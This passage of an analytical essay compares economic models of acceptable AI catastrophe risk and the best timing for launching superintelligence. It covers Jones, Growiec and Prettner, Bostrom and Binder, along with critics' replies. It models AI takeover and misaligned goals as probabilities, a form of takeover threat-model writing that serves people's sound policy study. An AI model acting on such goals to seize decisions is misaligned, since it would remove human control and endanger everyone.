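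Jones's later revision of the model removes some of this difficulty. According to Houlden's summary, the revised version adds up each generation's lifetime welfare and lets people discount their own futures at one rate while society discounts later generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent, an AI that brings infinite consumption and doubles life expectancy is worth a 25 percent risk. In slides summarizing the published paper, Jones reports that the cutoff for halved mortality is still about 25 percent when society gives future generations full weight. Without health gains, the cutoff is 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3. The 25 percent figure is thus much better supported than the 91 percent one.

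### Growiec and Prettner's far lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question and mostly get answers well below 1 percent. Their AI can do all economically valuable work better than people can, and it leads to catastrophe through a chain of events. The AI must first arrive (probability p₁) and take over society's main decisions (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human survival from the start (p₃). If they don't, they may go wrong later in an AI that can no longer correct them (p₄). The catastrophe probability is

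p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄].

Setting all four probabilities at 50 percent gives 19 percent. Extinction is possible only in the branch of the tree where the takeover happens. The same is true of explosive growth, because Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back.

The planner compares a safe world that grows at 1.75 percent a year with a post-takeover world that grows at 5 to 40 percent. In the preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth after the takeover is 30 percent. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent.

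The planner accepts a larger risk if the catastrophe comes later. The planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is equivalent to the 0.28 percent cutoff, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 makes up 0.28 percent of total welfare. If the danger is an AI whose goals go wrong after 50 years, the planner accepts a chance of about 1.2 percent. If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the preferred case never develops the AI.

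Jones's formula gives a much higher answer for the preferred case because the two papers measure the value of being alive differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption falls to a subsistence level, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, present utility is therefore within half a percent of its ceiling, so unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. The next table repeats their calculation with v set at 6 and nothing else changed.

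| γ | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner | Their cutoff | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 years | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years | 0.0012% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and curvature widely and describe their conclusions as robust, but they don't fit utility to what people pay for safety. At Jones's consumption figure of $40,000 a year, an American who valued a year of life at 430 years of consumption would pay around $17 million for it. The 0.28 percent cutoff is therefore weak evidence of how much risk people would accept given how they value their lives now.

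Like Jones, they find that curvature is important. At γ = 0.7 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for 30 percent growth. The effect of patience is also similar, despite their claim that a more patient population would accept more immediate risk. That claim holds at γ = 1, where lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 45 to 88 percent. But at γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, as Jones's analysis would predict for an AI that doesn't lengthen lives.

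Even at γ = 1, where the planner in the model is relatively willing to gamble, it would give up 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent chance that the AI causes immediate extinction. This figure is less sensitive to v than the cutoffs are, and would still be about 80 percent with v at 6.

Growiec and Prettner leave out health gains. They acknowledge that AI could reduce other dangers, but say it could also increase them, for instance by designing deadly pathogens. They also argue that the extinction risk from AI is far larger than the extinction risk it might remove from asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics and war. That is a reasonable point about extinction, but Jones's argument concerns ordinary deaths, and about one person in 100 dies each year. If lower mortality reduced their discount rate from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, their formula would give a cutoff of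 17 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

### What is known about curvature

Jones's main results give a cutoff of 35 percent at γ = 1.01 and 4.9 percent at γ = 2, and Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of γ between these two. With 10 percent growth and no health gain, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 26 percent at γ = 1.1, 17 percent at 1.25 and 10 percent at 1.5. At γ = 1.5, the cutoff rises to 17 percent with infinite consumption and to 34 percent with 10 percent growth and halved mortality.

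Growiec and Prettner consider 0.7 to 2 a comfortable range for γ, citing estimates by the economists Robert Hall, Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen. They think most of the evidence favors values above 1. These studies measure how people respond to ordinary changes in their circumstances, so applying them here assumes that the same curve describes people hundreds of times richer than anyone in the data.

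The value of life provides another check on γ. In Jones's model, a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by γ + 1/v percent, which is 1.2 percent for γ = 1 and 2.2 percent for γ = 2. The US Department of Transportation assumes 1 percent when it adjusts its value of a statistical life for income growth. If that is about right, γ is close to 1, at least near present incomes, which supports logarithmic utility.

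If γ is 1 or less, as with logarithmic utility, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100 percent, so the planner would accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses γ above 1. The objection is persuasive but limited, because nobody will have infinite consumption, and rejecting the extreme case doesn't tell us what γ is. A γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, but that doesn't guarantee caution. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, almost 18 times today's utility of 6, and the planner would still accept a 93 percent risk to reach it.

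Jones's more cautious results require a ceiling close to present life, and there is reason to doubt that as well. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's observation that new products may raise the ceiling. A person with unlimited money today can buy medicines and devices that no amount of money could have bought 1,000 years ago. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 in the γ = 2 case, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent, even without longer lives.

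Curvature in these models also governs both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to let consumption vary over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that neither need match humanity's attitude to extinction, and they suggest a more general form of utility that would separate risk aversion from willingness to vary consumption. Like Jones, they suspect that the political leaders and company executives who make the decisions will be unusually willing to take risks. They therefore treat the results for γ of 1 or below as a rough guide to what might happen, and keep 1.5 as their guide to what should happen.

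### Could AI halve mortality?

The cutoff changes a great deal even for modest health gains. The table applies Jones's formula to an AI that brings 10 percent growth.

| Fall in mortality | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 29% | 27% |
| 100% | 53% | 51% |

Growth of 10 percent together with a 10 percent fall in mortality justifies more risk than infinite consumption with mortality unchanged. Abolishing death would justify a risk of only about 50 percent, because the planner still discounts the future by 1 percent a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers far longer lives, puts the largest risk worth taking at 97 percent.

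Jones offers little evidence that mortality would halve. He argues that any AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would surely also produce medical advances, perhaps including cures for cancer and heart disease. This is plausible, but halving mortality would extend life far less in reality than in the model. Jones assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age, so halving the risk adds 100 years to the average life. In real populations, the death rate among adults doubles with roughly every eight years of age. Halving it at every age would make a 68-year-old about as likely to die as a 60-year-old is now, and would add only about eight years to life expectancy.

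For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, eight more years would justify a risk of about 14 percent, before counting any gain in income, and for a newborn who expects to live to 80, they would justify 6 percent. Both are well below the 25 percent that Jones's assumption produces. Curing particular diseases would also add only a limited number of years, since many of the people saved are old and would soon face other causes of death. A 200-year life expectancy would require medicine that slows or stops ageing.

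Health gains raise the cutoff substantially even if they arrive decades later. Suppose AI raises growth immediately but takes 20 years to halve mortality, because researchers must develop treatments, test them and get them to patients. Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 then falls from 29 to 23 percent. With a 50-year delay, it falls to 15 percent, still three times the cutoff without any health gain.

A more serious problem is that Jones attributes the entire health gain to the AI that might kill everyone. The paper's examples of medical progress are protein folding, drug discovery and image analysis, all of which AI was already doing when Jones wrote. In the 2025 slides, Jones lists a focus on narrow AI, for instance in medical research, among the possible ways to reduce existential risk. If narrow systems could halve mortality safely, people would live longer with or without the riskier AI. The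 riskier AI would then offer only faster growth, and its cutoff at γ = 2 would be 4.3 percent, slightly lower than the original 4.9 percent because people would have longer lives to lose.

If the safe route took 20 years to deliver what the riskier AI could deliver at once, the cutoff would be 12 percent. To use Jones's figure of 25 to 30 percent, a planner therefore has to believe that AI can greatly extend life and that no safer technology would do so for a very long time.

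## The case for early launch from the interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would stop people from ageing. He also mostly assumes that nothing else will do so first. He then asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest and best lives on average. This calculation doesn't count people who have not been born yet. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later.

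### The surgery analogy and the 97 percent cutoff

Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like a heart patient having a dangerous operation than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death but could add many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a more skillful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. For humanity, the untreated condition is ageing and disease, which together with other causes kill about 170,000 people a day.

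The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and people live another 1,400 years on average. Launching with catastrophe probability x raises life expectancy if

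(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

so the risk cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the two cutoffs rise to 98.6 and 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is far above the 25 to 30 percent that Jones obtains for halved mortality, because Bostrom assumes much longer lives and doesn't discount them in this version. Bostrom said in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that launching raises average life expectancy at any risk below that level.

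### How long to wait for a safer launch

Most of the paper concerns a third choice, which is to wait while research makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Research reduces the catastrophe probability p continuously at rate λ, so p = p₀ · exp(−λt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. Safety progress of 10 percent a year corresponds to λ = −ln(0.9), or 0.105. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

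E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)] / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · [1 − p₀ · exp(−λt)] / m₁.

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years of life that follow.

Now consider waiting one more year. Research lowers the launch risk by about λp, which is worth λp/m₁ years of life, and people also get to live the year itself. But a fraction m₀ of them die before the launch, and each of those people loses (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains and losses are equal:

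λp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the launch threshold,

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ),

and the time it takes to get there is t* = ln(p₀/p*) / λ. If today's risk is already below p*, the model recommends launching at once.

| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Wait if today's risk is 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
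| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where this table has 31, mistakenly repeating its figure for a starting risk of 80 percent. A LessWrong commenter who reimplemented the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting risk. At 10 percent safety progress, each doubling of the risk adds 6.6 years, whether from 20 to 40 percent or from 40 to 80. Even someone certain that a launch today would kill everyone would wait only 16 years, and raising the assumed probability of catastrophe from 50 to 95 percent adds only six years. In Jones's first model, by contrast, raising the yearly hazard from 1 to 2 percent cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

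The optimal wait depends at least as much on the rate of safety progress as on the starting risk. It is short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the optimal wait peaks at 9.6 years, when progress is about 8 percent a year.

Next year, the remaining wait will be a year shorter, because the model's threshold applies to the current risk, which will be lower by then. The commenter who corrected the table had also worried that the launch would never come, since people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and the recommended wait might be just as long for them.

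### Too many deaths in the model

The value of m₀ is more problematic, because at 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive would die in the next 12 months. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The two rates differ because most deaths occur in old age, so people can have 40 years left on average without one in 40 of them dying each year.

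This correction does not change the 97 percent cutoff, which depends only on average length of life. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. With a death rate of 0.8 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, the launch threshold falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent. The wait rises from eight months to about 11 years if the starting risk is 20 percent, and from 9.4 years to about 20 if it is 50 percent. These waits are slightly too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the correction lengthens the delay more than most of the refinements in the paper.

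### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next gives later years of life less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, the launch threshold becomes

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + λ).

If safety never improves, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the highest risk at which launching is advisable from 97 to 44 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the advice changes from launching immediately to never launching. Discounting matters much less when safety research is making progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the recommended wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

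For people now alive, some of the longest delays amount to never launching. With a 3 percent discount rate, safety progress of 0.1 percent a year and a starting risk of 99 percent, the model's optimal delay is 825 years. At the model's death rate, only about nine people now alive would live to see the launch.

If superintelligence also makes life better, each year of waiting costs more. Writing q₁/q₀ for the quality of life after the launch relative to before, the threshold is

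p* = (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + λ) · [1 − (q₀/q₁) · (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)].

However good the future becomes, the part in square brackets cannot exceed 1. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, the threshold therefore never rises above 34 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, waiting is better even if the future would be infinitely good, because a delay improves the chance of reaching it.

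Better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. When the risk starts at 50 percent and life after launch is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 0 to 5 percent lengthens the optimal wait from 9.4 to 12.5 years. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 9.2 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

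The last refinement is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by making utility proportional to quality-adjusted, discounted remaining life raised to the power 0.74. Doubling remaining life then multiplies utility by only 1.67, less than the doubling needed to justify the coin flip. The next table adds these refinements one at a time, assuming safety progress of 10 percent a year and Bostrom's original death rate.

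| Assumptions | Risk at launch, starting from 50% | Wait if today's risk is 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Risk aversion as well | 20.6% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

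This degree of risk aversion is mild. In the original choice between launching now and never, it lowers the cutoff from 97 to 93 percent, or from 33 to 26 percent if success adds only 20 years. Bostrom takes the exponent from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. Those estimates concern lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about gambles on lives of 1,400 years.

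### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely, because nobody can launch an AGI that does not exist yet and safety research may go faster at some stages than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, modify it and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress at first, followed by diminishing returns. In the paper's scenarios, progress after AGI is built runs at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

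The first 16 months of such a pause cut the catastrophe probability almost in half. The next five years, at 10 percent a year, cut the remainder by 41 percent. The table gives the best length of pause in three of the scenarios. All three assume progress of 10 percent a year before AGI exists and during the five-year stage, as well as the 3 percent discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the risk aversion described above.

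| AGI becomes available | Pause if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| In 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The pauses in the bottom row are short because 20 years of research have already removed 88 percent of the risk. Elsewhere in the table, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. Under the threshold formula without risk aversion, it is worth waiting through the opening burst if the risk is above 3 percent, through the following year if it is above 12 percent, and through the five-year stage if it is above 25 percent. After that, it is worth waiting only if the risk is above 53 percent. The recommended pause therefore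 depends heavily on how long the burst lasts, and the durations are illustrative guesses.

If AGI were available today with a 95 percent probability of catastrophe, the best plan in this model would be to deploy it after a pause of 6.3 years, when it would still have a 29 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can speed up AGI development. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in 20 years and launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. The best plan is to build AGI immediately if possible, pause for 4.1 years, and then launch at a risk of about 19 percent. On the normal schedule, the launch would come after a little over 20 years, at a risk of about 4 percent. The best plan therefore accepts 15 percentage points of extra risk to launch 16 years earlier. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It makes sense only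 if researchers would still get the full burst of safety progress after skipping two decades of preparation, as Bostrom assumes.

### Testing before launch

So far the planner has known the probability of catastrophe. In the final version, the planner thinks that probability is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent when AGI first exists. The system undergoes a safety test each time research cuts its risk by another fifth, and its probability of failing equals its risk at that point.

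The first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The planner then decides whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backward from the end of the process.

In one scenario where AGI is available immediately, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises in both, by 3.6 and 3.0 percent. The gains are small partly because the tests are crude. They can usually identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They are also useless if the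 people in charge would launch a system that failed them.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, and hasty regulation could create paperwork without reducing the danger. If campaigners issue warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them.

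Development might also continue out of sight, moving to less careful companies, less cooperative countries, or military programs exempt from the pause. Countries that sign an agreement might cheat or accuse one another of cheating, and talk of a pause could alert governments to the strategic value of AI and intensify their rivalry. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended.

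The list also includes political and economic harms. A pause could cause a recession, require oppressive enforcement, radicalize some supporters or lead AI companies to play down the risks. It would prolong exposure to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, and a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom concedes that a failed campaign for a pause might also do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

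The danger also depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But leads are currently only a few months long, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarization. A global ban with strict verification would close some loopholes, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent.

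One reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that many of these items describe pauses that fail, so they don't count against a pause that works. It adds that the world controls nuclear material without global totalitarianism. Both points are fair, but a decision-maker has to choose before knowing whether a pause will work. Bostrom also gives no probabilities for the items on the list.

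The timing formula at least shows how large those probabilities would have to be to outweigh the benefit of waiting. With safety progress of 10 percent a year and Bostrom's death rate, if the initial risk is 20 percent, the ideal wait is eight months and raises life expectancy only from 1,120 to 1,120.8 years. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the gain. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the ideal wait raises life expectancy from 700 to 910 years and is worthwhile unless the chance of permanence exceeds 24 percent. If the initial risk is 95 percent, that threshold is 96 percent. The list of dangers is therefore a strong argument against pausing for people who think the risk is modest, but not for those who think catastrophe is likely.

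### People who do not exist yet

Most of the criticism on LessWrong concerned the decision to count only people now alive. The user habryka argued that this choice determines the answer before any calculation. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and if they had, there might be no one alive today.

Bostrom replied in the thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He said it could be one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and that working out its implications separately is useful. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people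 is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a modest concern for future generations would overturn the model's advice to hurry. The commenter who found the misprint supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the extinction risk at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so a small sacrifice greatly reduces the risk. Binder's earlier timing rule, which aims to protect the long-term future, leaves out ordinary deaths.

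Existing people also care about more than their own lifespan. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers affection between relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept some haste for their grandparents'. The model leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which has no comparable offset.

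### The 1,400 years

Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. At 10 percent safety progress, a million years of life would raise the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because a longer future makes a failed launch and a death before the launch worse in nearly the same proportion. The formula therefore doesn't support one commenter's claim that a million years would have produced "launch immediately" in all but extreme cases.

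A much smaller gain would change the advice. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 6.4 percent, and the recommended wait would be 11 years for a starting risk of 20 percent and 20 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. The case for haste therefore depends on AI coming close to ending ageing, though exactly how close makes little difference.

The case for early launch also depends on the benefits reaching most people. Another commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires could afford the treatments. If one survivor in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the probability of catastrophe below which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one in 100 lived that long, it would fall to 25 percent.

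Several critics complained that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence, though the paper does explore the possibility. In one scenario, AGI is available now, launching it carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety progress slows to 5 percent a year after an initial burst. If ordinary mortality dropped at once to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. In the thread, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but noted that it has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which Bostrom considers another reason to pause late instead of early. The critics are right that the likelihood of such progress belongs in the main calculation, because people can expect to lose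 less by waiting if longer lives are likely, even before the progress occurs.

The model also treats a failed launch as equivalent to death. One commenter argued that it could be worse, for instance if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life is good, the cutoff would be 49 percent. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of building one would be higher than the cutoffs suggest.

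### The speed of safety research

The rate of safety progress is the hardest part of the model to check. Bostrom doesn't estimate it, and the tables cover rates from 0 to 99 percent a year. One reader replied that, by their own estimates of danger and progress, even selfish people should wait a long time. In the tables, the optimal wait is 93 years if the starting risk is 95 percent, safety progress is 1 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent.

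However, slow safety progress supports a long wait only when the starting risk is very high. At a starting risk of 50 percent, with no discounting, the optimal wait in the model is nine years if progress is 10 percent a year, but immediate launch is optimal if progress is 1 percent a year. Doubt that safety research will succeed can therefore be a reason to launch sooner rather than to delay.

The formula also assumes that risk falls as time passes. Risk falls because people do research, so what researchers do during a pause matters as much as its length. A pause could help them, or it could deprive them of funding and of advanced systems to study. If it stopped safety research, λ would be zero, and existing people would gain nothing from the pause at any risk below 97 percent. If it doubled the rate of progress from 10 to 20 percent a year, the launch threshold would fall from 18.6 to 9.8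 percent.

### Whose consent

The patient in the surgery analogy decides whether to have the operation, but Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent when the patient is all of humanity. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but if he is right, the model's utility function does not match the preferences of the people whose interests it is meant to serve.

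Kulveit made a similar point, and Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. The paper includes a disclaimer that it does not advocate any particular policy. Haggstrom and Kulveit both doubt that readers will respect the disclaimer, and expect people to cite the calculations as a general argument for speed.

Bostrom's analysis strengthens the case for asking people, because it implies that they want different launch dates. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone in their late eighties, who has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying each year, should want a launch after four months. Someone of about 60, with a 1 percent chance, should be willing to wait about 17 years if that chance never rose. Bostrom also expects poor and unhappy people to favor an earlier date, since they have less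 to lose.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward, but this depends on who counts as worst off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, a person who has lived about 70 years has already had most of what life offers, so the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come much later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't measure how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so.

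## The case for long delay from the interests of future generations

In Bostrom's timing model, short waits are best because people now alive keep dying. If the planner counts everyone who might ever live, those deaths matter much less to the choice of launch date. New generations replace the people who die and can enjoy whatever AI eventually brings, but there would be no new generations after an existential catastrophe. The main risk of waiting is then that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

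Philosophers call this kind of danger a state risk, because it lasts as long as humanity stays in its present state. The one-time danger of launching AI is a transition risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the comparison for future work that "might never get done", but Bostrom had argued for patience on these grounds more than 20 years earlier.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

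In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should care far more about safety than speed. An advanced civilization could support enormous numbers of good lives across many galaxies. Each year of delay loses some of that potential, but far less than a catastrophe, which would lose all of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, on this view lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

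If the future would last a billion years, delaying AI by 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same share in expectation. By the same reasoning, reducing extinction risk by one in a million would justify a delay of up to 1,000 years.

Delay has to reduce the total risk, however, including the risk that humanity dies out during the delay. Even if natural disasters were the only danger, at a commonly cited rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving 10 million years would be about 1 in 22,000. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how quickly the risk from AI falls compared with how quickly the other risks add up.

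### Binder's launch rule

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) considers a planner whose only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are compatible with ours. The model assumes that an aligned system would end all other existential risks and that a misaligned one would cause extinction.

Let b be the yearly background hazard, the chance of extinction from causes other than AI. (In Jones's second model, b was the birth rate.) As in Bostrom's model, research reduces the launch risk p from its present value p₀ at rate λ. If the launch happens after t years, the chance of success is

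exp(−bt) · [1 − p₀ · exp(−λt)].

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Another year of research lowers p by about λp, which raises the second factor by a proportion λp/(1 − p). The same year lowers the first factor by a proportion b. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives the launch threshold

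p* = b/(b + λ).

This is the same as the threshold for present people, except that humanity's background hazard replaces an individual's death rate and no danger remains after a successful launch. The background hazard is much smaller than the death rate, so the threshold is much lower.

Binder's example uses a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, which makes the threshold about 0.9 percent. The table compares the resulting waits with those from Bostrom's simplest model at the same rate of progress.

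| Launch risk today | Wait, counting people now alive | Wait, counting all generations | Humanity's chance if it launches now | Humanity's chance if it waits for Binder's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years | 95% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 80% | 96% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 44 years | 5% | 95% |

Counting future generations lengthens the wait by about three decades for most of these starting risks. The wait does not grow to millions of years, because after a few decades of steady progress little AI risk is left to remove. But at the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 2.3 billion people would die during even a 38-year wait, and Binder's calculation leaves out these deaths.

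The background hazard also limits how long waiting can make sense. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the starting risk. Even if AI becomes perfectly safe during a wait of t years, the probability of success is at most exp(−bt), where b is the annual background hazard. The best wait is therefore never longer than −ln(1 − p₀)/b years. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the limit is 51 years for a starting risk of 5 percent and 693 years for a starting risk of 50 percent.

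Binder points out that if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch AI no matter how dangerous it remains, because humanity would otherwise die out. A permanent ban is never the best policy in this model.

### How dangerous the world is without AI

Estimates of the background hazard vary by a factor of about 1,000, depending mainly on which dangers they include. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts natural disasters at about 0.0001 percent a year and nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives much higher figures for newer dangers, including 1 in 30 per century for engineered pandemics. His estimates for everything except AI total about 9 percent per century, or roughly 0.1 percent a year, the value in Binder's example.

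The next table shows the results of Binder's formula for these figures, still assuming safety progress of 10 percent a year. The last row uses a much more pessimistic assumption for comparison.

| Dangers other than AI | Background hazard per year | Launch threshold | Wait if today's launch risk is 5% | Wait if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 81 years | 103 years |
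| Nuclear war only | 0.001% | 0.009% | 59 years | 81 years |
| Engineered pandemics only | 0.034% | 0.32% | 26 years | 48 years |
| All of Ord's non-AI risks | 0.1% | 0.9% | 16 years | 38 years |
| Pessimistic assumption | 1% | 8.7% | None | 17 years |

A tenfold difference in the background hazard changes the wait by about 22 years. When safety progress is this fast, most people would still recommend waiting decades, even if they disagreed widely about other dangers.

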